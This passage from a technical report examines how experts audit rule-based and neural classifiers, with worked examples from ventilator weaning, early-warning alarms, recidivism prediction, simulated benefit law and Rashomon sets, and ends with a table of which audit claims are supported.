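| Version | AUC, same unit | AUC, other unit | Change in the other unit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, all 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 | – |
| Disputed rules shrunk | 0.812 | 0.796 | +0.005 (−0.002 to 0.011) |
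| 1 rule removed | 0.814 | 0.797 | +0.006 (0.001 to 0.011) |
| 3 rules removed | 0.814 | 0.799 | +0.007 (0.002 to 0.013) |
| 5 rules removed | 0.813 | 0.797 | +0.006 (0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 7 rules removed | 0.810 | 0.797 | +0.006 (−0.0004 to 0.012) |
| 10 rules removed | 0.808 | 0.795 | +0.003 (−0.003 to 0.010) |
| 11 rules removed | 0.808 | 0.796 | +0.004 (−0.002 to 0.011) |

Removing three rules gave the best result in the other unit. Without them, the model would correctly rank about seven more out of 1,000 random pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful period. The researchers consider the differences unlikely to matter clinically, presumably because the patients in the two units were fairly similar. The units also belong to the same medical centre and use the same brand of record-keeping software.

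Removing a single rule produced about four fifths of the gain. The researchers had no spare dataset for choosing how many rules to remove, so they reported every version. Anyone who picks the best version after seeing these results will slightly overestimate how well it would do elsewhere.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the clinicians' answers, because the method of calculating the weights changed too. RuleFit had set its weights with the lasso, but for every version that used the answers, the researchers recalculated the weights with ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and tends to spread an effect over overlapping rules. The comparison doesn't include a version that recalculated all 46 weights with ridge regression but without the answers.

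The researchers also point out that the drop in AUC between the two units shrank from 0.026 for RuleFit to 0.013 with seven rules removed. But more than half of this reduction came from a lower AUC in the first unit, which is not an improvement.

The results did not depend much on who answered. When the researchers used only the attending physicians' answers, eight of the eleven most disputed rules stayed the same, and performance was similar.

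### The dispute about hours intubated

The clinicians and the data disagreed most about a rule that covers children who had been intubated for 12 hours and were slightly less sedated than average. The rule excludes children whom staff had recently recorded as ineligible for a test of breathing without much support. Counting up from the lowest chance of success, the clinicians ranked this subgroup 43rd of 46. The training data put it lowest, because none of the subgroup's periods in that data led to success. The subgroup's success rates in the other two datasets were 20% and 40%, which suggests that zero was too low.

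The way the researchers selected the data may partly explain the zero. They included only intubations that lasted more than 24 hours and recorded the outcome 12 hours after each period. For a period that ended 12 hours after intubation, the outcome was the child's condition at 24 hours. The data excluded children who had come off the ventilator before then, so hardly any success was possible.

The clinicians may have misunderstood the rule too. The survey showed "hours intubated" with a value of 12, which meant that the child was still on the ventilator after 12 hours. A typical intubation lasted about four days. A clinician could instead take the value to mean that doctors had judged the child ready to come off the ventilator after only 12 hours, which would suggest healthy lungs. The researchers think the wording may have misled the clinicians.

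Removing the rule was probably sensible, since the model then did better in the other unit. But the clinicians may have been picturing a different group of children when they answered. A clearer label, such as "still on the ventilator after 12 hours", and a second round of estimates would show whether any disagreement remains. If the hospital wants predictions for the first day, it also needs data on shorter intubations.

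Two other disputed rules cover children intubated for about two and a half weeks and about three and a half weeks. The clinicians rated these children's chances lower than the data indicated. Nearly all children eventually come off the ventilator, so the researchers suspect that the clinicians gave too much weight to the duration. The method still penalizes these rules.

Removing rules also can't correct a poorly chosen outcome. Periods in which doctors made no attempt to remove the tube count as unsuccessful, so the model mainly predicts when doctors will try. The researchers would have preferred to predict the earliest time an attempt would succeed, but the data don't show what would have happened if doctors had tried sooner.

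### Rebuilding the rules of an early warning system

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, clinicians rewrote rules as well as removing them. The system raises an alarm if it expects a patient's circulation or breathing to become unstable within three hours. The researchers developed it with data from 1,702 patients at a hospital in Guangzhou, China, and measured its performance with the F1 score:

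F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is high only if most alarms are right and the system also catches most events.

| Stage | Rules | F1, Guangzhou test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Rules extracted from a random forest | 3,198 | 0.48 |
| After selection by the lasso | 389 | 0.52 |
| After expert review, rebuilding and new thresholds | 180 | 0.56 |

The last row combines several changes. First, 209 rules were removed, based partly on the three experts' plausibility scores. Fifteen experts then examined the 180 remaining rules. For each rule, they saw the training cases that had triggered it, including the patients' vital signs in the three hours before. They could change the rule's conditions or add new ones, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Finally, a program searched for the thresholds that worked best with the rebuilt rules.

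The experts' contribution can't be separated from this retraining. The study doesn't report the result of searching for new thresholds for the 389 rules without the experts' changes, or of selecting 180 rules by accuracy alone. Either step could have produced some or all of the increase from 0.52 to 0.56. The lasso had already produced an increase of the same size without experts.

These experts could see the cases, which helped them find out why a rule raised an alarm but also made it easier to tailor the rule to those patients. The researchers guarded against this by showing the experts only training cases.

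On 4,177 patients from Boston, the rebuilt system had an F1 of 0.53, against 0.48 for the random forest with its threshold chosen to maximize F1. But the forest caught 1,109 of the 2,529 events, compared with 1,045 for the rebuilt system, and its first correct alarm came a median of 40 minutes before the event rather than 20. The rebuilt system did better on F1 because it raised fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that about three quarters of its alarms were right, compared with just over half for the forest. The rebuilt system might therefore suit a ward where staff have started to ignore alarms, but the forest might be the better choice if they need time to prepare treatment.

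The researchers think the experts' caution may explain why the system misses more than half of the events. Its rules average about nine conditions, and each additional condition makes an alarm less likely, as in the cancer study.

### Removing features from a neural classifier

People can judge a neural network's internal features in a similar way, although the network has no rules to delete. Researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the first network's activity into many of these features. Each feature responds to only a few kinds of text, so a person can read those texts and work out what the feature represents.

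Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied this to a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. In the training data, gender correlated with profession. If all the nurses in a dataset are women and all the professors are men, a classifier can get every answer right by detecting gender. The researchers identified the features that influenced the classifier, judged by hand whether each was relevant to the task, and switched off 55 that they considered irrelevant, such as features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

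The classifier almost stopped depending on gender when tested on balanced biographies, in which gender no longer tracked profession. Most of the improvement came from switching the features off, before any retraining. For comparison, Marks and colleagues used the balanced biographies to find the 55 features that contributed most to detecting gender, and switched those off instead. Switching off the features chosen by hand worked just as well, even though the people choosing them had used only the biased data.

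This is close to what Caruana recommends for additive models, since the network first learns the bias and someone then removes the part that carries it. But the researchers designed the experiment around gender, so they knew what kind of fault to expect. Finding an unexpected fault would probably be harder, as it was for users of other explanation methods. An auditor who asked only whether each feature was relevant would also miss the asthma problem, because asthma is relevant to pneumonia but the model has the direction of its effect wrong.

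Later studies used the same collection of biographies, but several replaced the human judge with an automatic procedure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) does this to measure how good a set of features is:

score = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy with balanced training data − accuracy before)

If removal raises the accuracy from 60% to 84%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90%, the score is 24/30, or 0.8. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tests switching off between 1 and 200 features, using autoencoders specialized in rare concepts. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines several autoencoders and removes the features that contribute most to predicting gender. All three procedures need data labelled by gender, so someone must already have identified the fault. A person can read a feature and reject it without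 such labels.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) returns to having people choose which features to remove. Its method, CircuitLasso, trains a sparse linear classifier on the features, much as RuleFit does with rules, and ranks the features by influence. The researchers then pick out the ones linked to gender and set them to zero. Compared with the 2024 method, CircuitLasso takes much less computing time, especially for large models. It also uses fewer features, so a person should have less to inspect.

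## What verdicts on single rules show about the whole classifier

Even if an auditor judges every rule correctly, patients and defendants receive the predictions of the whole classifier, which can go wrong in ways that checking each rule separately would not reveal.

### Rules that add up

In an invented rule ensemble, the score starts at −2, warning sign A adds 1.5, and warning sign B adds 1.2. A third rule, "A and B", subtracts from the score. A doctor will probably find this rule odd, since it makes patients with both warning signs look safer.

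| Patient has | Risk without the third rule | Risk if it subtracts 1 | Risk if it subtracts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Only A | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Only B | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Both | 67% | 43% | 21% |

Subtracting 1 is sensible if A and B are partly signs of the same problem, such as two blood tests that both indicate poor kidney function. Without the third rule, the model would count that problem twice. With it, patients with both signs have a risk of 43%, still higher than with either sign alone.

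If the third rule subtracts 2, a patient with sign A would perversely look safer after developing sign B as well. The rule's text is the same in both models, and in both it lowers the score. If the rule subtracts *c*, then B changes the score of a patient who already has A by 1.2 − *c*, so the auditor needs to know whether *c* is larger than 1.2. If it is, the pattern may still be real, for instance if patients with both signs went straight to intensive care, but the auditor would need to investigate it in the same way as the asthma rule.

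An analyst could also write the perverse model with different rules:

- A without B: add 1.5
- B without A: add 1.2
- A and B: add 0.7

The predictions are the same as before, including the 21% for patients with both signs. But every rule now adds to the risk, so an auditor who reads them one at a time would probably approve all three.

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show that in any model with separate terms for single inputs and for combinations of inputs, someone can move an effect from one kind of term to the other without changing any prediction. They give an example of a model with two yes-or-no inputs, written in four ways that seem to contradict each other but always give the same output. They also found terms that led to contradictory conclusions in models trained on real datasets.

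They solve this by writing every model in one standard form. Each input gets its average effect, and the combination gets only what the single inputs can't explain. Suppose half of all patients have sign A and half have sign B, independently of each other. In the model that subtracts 1, sign A adds 1.5 for patients without B and 0.5 for patients with B, which is 1.0 on average. Sign B adds 0.7 on average. Every patient's score then differs by 0.25 from what these averages predict. In the model that subtracts 2, the average effects fall to 0.5 and 0.2, so having or lacking a sign moves a score only 0.25 (for A) or 0.1 (for B) from the overall mean. The combination moves it 0.5, so it matters more than either sign.

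The averages depend on the patient population. If only 10% of patients had sign B, sign A would add 1.4 on average in the first model instead of 1.0. Lengerich and colleagues therefore weight the averages by how common each combination of signs is. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) applies the same correction to tree ensembles, starting with the terms that combine the most inputs.

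An auditor would probably find it easier to look at the predicted risk for each combination of overlapping rules. Ten overlapping rules allow up to 1,024 combinations, but a program can list just the ones that occur in the data and flag any in which an extra warning sign lowers the predicted risk.

### When acceptable rules give unacceptable results

Some classifiers predict the outcome whenever at least one of their rules applies. Suppose a hospital uses 20 such rules to raise alarms, and each gives a false alarm for 2% of healthy patients. A doctor could reasonably accept that rate for every one of the rules. But if the false alarms are independent, the share of healthy patients who trigger at least one is

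1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

If the same patients tend to trigger several rules, the share is smaller. To find out, the auditor has to run all the rules together on data.

A gap between groups may appear only in the error rates of the whole classifier, as it did with the CORELS lists. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) tested a model with a single rule on the Broward County data. The rule predicts arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or younger and no arrest for everyone else. It does not mention race, but among people who were not arrested again, it wrongly predicted arrest about 10% more often for African-Americans than for Caucasians. Among people who were arrested again, it missed about 10% more of the Caucasians. The median age was 27 for the African-Americans and 33 for the Caucasians.

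This can happen even if the rule is equally accurate for young people in both groups. For example, suppose each group has 1,000 members, and in both groups 60% of young people and 30% of older people are arrested again.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 24 or younger | 400 | 200 |
| Young people arrested again | 240 | 120 |
| Older people arrested again | 180 of 600 | 240 of 800 |
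| Wrong prediction of arrest, among those not arrested | 160 of 580 (28%) | 80 of 640 (12.5%) |
| Wrong prediction of no arrest, among those arrested | 180 of 420 (43%) | 240 of 360 (67%) |

An innocent member of group 1 is more than twice as likely to be labelled a future offender as an innocent member of the other group, only because group 1 has more young people. An auditor could check the rule separately in each group, find the same 60% both times, and approve it.

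Whether this makes the model unfair is disputed. Rudin and colleagues point out that one could compare error rates only between people of the same age. The age model would then pass easily, because it treats everyone of the same age alike. But any policy aimed at young people would still affect African-Americans more. Rudin and colleagues don't try to settle the question, but argue that it is at least easier to debate when the model is readable than when it is secret.

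Comparing similar people doesn't always remove the gap in false positive rates between groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of recidivism risk scores, compared black and white defendants with similar numbers of prior offences. Considerable differences remained, including among those with few priors, and also among defendants charged only with a misdemeanour, the least serious category.

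The auditor therefore needs to count the whole classifier's errors by group, which requires data on group membership even if the classifier doesn't use it. Rules taken from a surrogate, even one with high fidelity, can all look acceptable while the model itself relies on a forbidden input.

### What a sample of rules supports

An auditor who can't read thousands of rules may read a random sample instead. If a share ε of the rules is bad, the chance that *n* randomly drawn rules include no bad one is

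(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 5% and *n* = 60, this chance is 4.6%. So if all 60 rules in the sample are acceptable, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the classifier's rules are bad. In a classifier with 1,000 rules, up to about 50 could still be bad. If one of the 60 rules is bad, the upper limit rises to about 8%.

A useful approximation for the sample size is

n = (1/ε) × ln(1/δ)

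where δ is the chance of missing the problem that the auditor will tolerate. With δ = 5%, she needs about 60 rules for a limit of 5% and about 300 for a limit of 1%. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, give a formula of the same form for auditors who can't see the rules and can only ask for predictions. To find out whether a model depends on postcode, for example, such an auditor would query random pairs of cases that differ only in postcode.

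The sample has to be random. If the auditor reads the 60 rules with the largest weights, she learns a lot about those rules, but the calculation doesn't apply to the others.

The 5% limit is also a share of the rules, not of the people they affect. Suppose a decision tree has 1,000 rules, and the only bad one decides 20% of all cases. A sample of 60 rules has a 6% chance of including it. To limit the number of people affected, the auditor can instead draw 60 cases at random and read the rule that decides each one. If all of those rules are acceptable, she can be 95% confident that bad rules decide at most about 5% of cases. In this example she would almost certainly find the bad rule. With a rule ensemble, she would have to read every rule that applies to each case and judge their combined effect. Even if bad rules decide less than 5% of cases, those could include every case in a small group,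 such as all the patients with asthma.

An auditor cannot prove from a sample that a certain kind of rule is absent. Yadav and colleagues describe a method for checking whether a hidden decision tree uses a particular input. The auditor submits cases and receives each prediction along with the path through the tree that led to it. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the size of the tree, because the input might appear only at the last branching point the auditor reaches. On standard datasets, the method needed considerably fewer queries on average.

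An auditor with the complete list of rules can avoid this problem. A text search takes seconds to find every rule that names race or postcode, so the auditor only needs to sample for questions that require an expert's judgement.

### Accurate networks that had not learned the law

An auditor who reads every rule may still overlook a condition that the rules all leave out. Experiments with artificial legal cases have shown that accuracy tests can miss the same fault.

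Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a husband or wife in hospital. A person qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The person has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The person has paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The person is married to the patient.
4. The person is not absent from the United Kingdom.
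5. The person has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The hospital is within a certain distance if the patient is staying there, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon generated 2,400 cases, half of them eligible, each with 12 relevant inputs and 52 irrelevant ones. He trained three neural networks of different depths on these cases. The networks correctly classified between 98.75% and 99.25% of 2,000 new cases.

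He then tested the age condition separately, using cases that met all the other conditions and varied only in age and sex. Two of the networks granted the benefit at almost any age. The third used age, but its limits were far too low, and the gap between those for men and women was 15 years instead of five. It was also the least accurate of the three. All three networks ignored the distance condition.

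The networks could be so accurate because ineligible people in the data usually failed several conditions at once. For each condition, Bench-Capon had created 200 cases that definitely failed it, and filled in their other values at random. His explanation assumes that a random value fails a condition half the time. A network that checks *k* conditions correctly and assumes that the others hold will then wrongly accept

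(6 − k) × 200 × (1/2)ᵏ

of the 1,200 ineligible people, while getting all the eligible ones right.

| Conditions the network checks | Ineligible people it accepts | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 6 | 99.7% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% |

A network that applies four of the six conditions reaches 99% accuracy, about what Bench-Capon's networks achieved. When he tested them on cases in which ineligible people failed exactly one condition, their accuracy fell to between 72% and 77%. If half of those cases were eligible, a network that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%, so the networks had probably learned even those four imperfectly.

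Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software and a limit of 50 miles for the distance. They call the conditions that justify a decision its rationale. They trained each type of network 50 times and also tried a much larger training set. These are the average accuracies for the simplest type:

| Training data | Ordinary test | Ineligible people fail one condition | Age condition | Distance condition |
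|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| 2,400 cases, ineligible people fail one condition | 96% | 91% | 86% | 86% |
| 50,000 cases, ineligible people fail one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97% |

Half of the cases in the distance test are eligible, so a network that ignored distance and accepted everybody would score 50%, which is the score in the first row. Twenty times as much ordinary data helped only a little, while 2,400 better-chosen cases helped a lot, but choosing those cases required someone who already knew the conditions. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have preferred the networks in the first row to those in the third.

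The networks could learn both conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the four other conditions and the irrelevant inputs, the networks scored 98% or more on the age and distance tests, even with ordinary training data.

### The same fault with a real law

Both studies used an invented benefit, so Steging and colleagues also tried part of Dutch tort law, which determines when someone must repair the damage from a wrongful act. They described the law with ten yes-or-no inputs and five conditions. One condition is that the act can be attributed to the person (imputability).

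Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 possible cases, of which 112 lead to a duty to repair and 912 do not. Only 16 of the 912 fail on imputability alone. An ordinary test drew half of its cases from the 912, so a network that ignored imputability completely would be wrong on

½ × 16/912 = 0.9%

of that test and would still score about 99%.

The networks trained on 500 cases scored between 98% and 99%. On the special test for imputability they scored between 91% and 94%, but accepting every case in that test would have scored 87.5%. When the act was not imputable, the correct output was 0, but the deepest networks gave 0.875 on average. Steging and colleagues conclude that these networks decided 87.5% of such cases wrongly, although the accuracy they report for the same networks implies about two thirds. By either figure, the networks largely ignored the condition. The problem almost disappeared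 when the training data covered all possible cases.

A program that learns rules from such data could leave out the same conditions. In the pension example, it might produce the rule "if the person is married to the patient, is in the country, has little capital and has paid contributions, grant the benefit". Every condition in this rule comes from the law. A lawyer would probably notice that the rule doesn't mention age. The omission is much harder to spot if the classifier consists of 200 partial rules, because none of them would normally contain all six conditions.

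The expert would therefore do better to list the necessary conditions before reading any rules. The analyst can then follow the procedure of Steging and colleagues, first checking that the classifier is accurate and then testing each condition with cases in which only that condition varies. In medicine nobody has a complete list of these conditions, so the tests can cover only the ones an expert thinks of.

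The experiments don't show how often real classifiers have such gaps. Bench-Capon suggests that people mostly apply for a benefit when they have some chance of getting it. Real applicants might then fail only one or two conditions, and networks would learn the conditions better from their cases. But he adds that this assumes applicants understand the rules, and that a developer who doesn't know the conditions can't tell whether their data is like this.

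### Many rule sets for the same data

A classifier can pass all these tests and still be only one of many that fit the data about equally well. *VAR* (2025) traces this observation, known as the Rashomon effect, to the statistician Leo Breiman. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, measured the effect for classifiers that predict the outcome if any of their rules applies. They gave each set of rules a score, for which lower is better:

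score = share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The Rashomon set contains every set of rules whose score is below a chosen limit. On records of 6,489 people from the COMPAS data, one limit gave 1,409 such sets. They differed widely in fairness between men and women, for example in how often they wrongly predicted re-arrest for each group.

Another of their examples includes two sets of rules with similar accuracy but very different gaps between races in how often they predict re-arrest. An auditor who happened to receive one set could reach a different conclusion about fairness than an auditor who received the other.

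Ciaperoni and colleagues call these models "near-optimal", which is generous here. In the example about race, accuracy ranges from 56% to 65%, and predicting "no" for everybody would be right about 55% of the time. Some of the variation in fairness may therefore come from sets of rules that nobody would want to use. A stricter limit on what counts as near-optimal would leave fewer sets and probably less variation.

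The number of alternatives also depends heavily on the data. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) counts near-optimal decision trees for a range of datasets and reports one for the Bank dataset, two for Credit, 22 for Adult, 140,517 for Electricity and more than 3.5 million for Jannis. So an auditor can't assume that there are thousands of alternatives, or that there are none.

Such counts can be too low because most methods first reduce inputs such as age to a few possible cut-offs. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report in *ArborEnum* that methods using coarse cut-offs can miss many trees and even important inputs. Their algorithm is the first to find all near-optimal trees while using the natural order of such values.

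The counts can also be too high, because some of the trees differ only in how they are written. Suppose the outcome occurs only if A and B are both present. One tree can test A first and another can test B first, and both will make the same predictions for everyone. The first contains the rule "if not A, predict no", and the second contains "if not B, predict no". *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found a substantial number of these duplicates in real Rashomon sets, and showed that a standard measure of how much each input matters can give very different results for two equivalent trees.

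Yadav and colleagues call a property of a model testable if any two models that always give the same predictions must share it. An error rate is testable, but whether a model contains an odd-looking rule is not, as the two ways of writing the model with signs A and B show. A verdict about a rule's wording may therefore not apply to another version of the classifier that makes the same predictions.

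### What the alternatives mean for a verdict

An auditor's verdicts on one set of rules apply only to that set. They don't show that the outcome depends on the inputs those rules use, since another set may predict it equally well from different inputs. When Rudin and colleagues built models to imitate COMPAS scores, they found that for every model that used race, there was one without race that was almost as accurate. They concluded that race is not necessarily an important factor in COMPAS.

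Retraining can also replace an approved set of rules with a different one, even if accuracy hardly changes. The auditor would then have to compare the two sets and review at least the rules that changed.

To find out whether an input matters for the task, an analyst can check how much each near-optimal set relies on it. Ciaperoni and colleagues calculate

reliance = score with the input scrambled / original score

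for every set and report the lowest and highest values. If even the lowest value is well above 1, all the near-optimal sets depend on the input. If the lowest is about 1, at least one set can do without it. In a Rashomon set of 2,003 COMPAS models, random samples of 400 gave nearly the same range as the full set, so the analyst doesn't have to examine every model.

When the auditor rejects a rule, the Rashomon effect means the developer can search for another rule set that predicts about as well without the fault, instead of deleting the rule and accepting the loss of accuracy. Ciaperoni and colleagues kept the fairest quarter of their 1,409 sets by a chosen measure, then picked the one with the best score. *Falling Trees* (2026) cites further work that found fair, robust or privacy-preserving models among near-optimal ones. But the auditor also has to review the new rules in the replacement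 set.

### Which claims the verdicts support

This table assumes that all the verdicts are correct. Except where it mentions a sample or a surrogate, it also assumes that the auditor has read every rule and that the classifier itself uses those rules.

| Claim | Do the verdicts support it? | Reason or further test |
|---|---|---|
| This rule is problematic for the stated use | Yes | This is what the auditor judged |
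| No single rule is problematic for the stated use | Yes | The auditor has read them all |
| At most about 5% of the rules are problematic | With a further test | Draw about 60 rules at random and find no bad one |
| Problematic rules decide few cases | With a further test | Draw cases at random and read the rules that decide them |
| The rules work sensibly together | With a further test | Calculate the risk for each combination that occurs in the data |
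| Error rates are similar across groups | With a further test | Count the whole classifier's errors in each group |
| The classifier applies every condition the law requires | With a further test | Use cases that fail only one condition |
| A pattern exists for the reason the experts give | With a further test | Count cases with and without the suspected cause separately, since experts and data can agree for different reasons |
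| The outcome can't be predicted well without a certain input | With a further test | Check how much other near-optimal models rely on it |
| The classifier is accurate | No | Acceptable rules can still predict poorly |
| A neural network is acceptable because its surrogate's rules are | No | The verdicts apply to the surrogate |
| These rules are the only good explanation of the data | No | Other rule sets may fit equally well |
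| The classifier will still be acceptable after retraining | No | Retraining can produce different rules |
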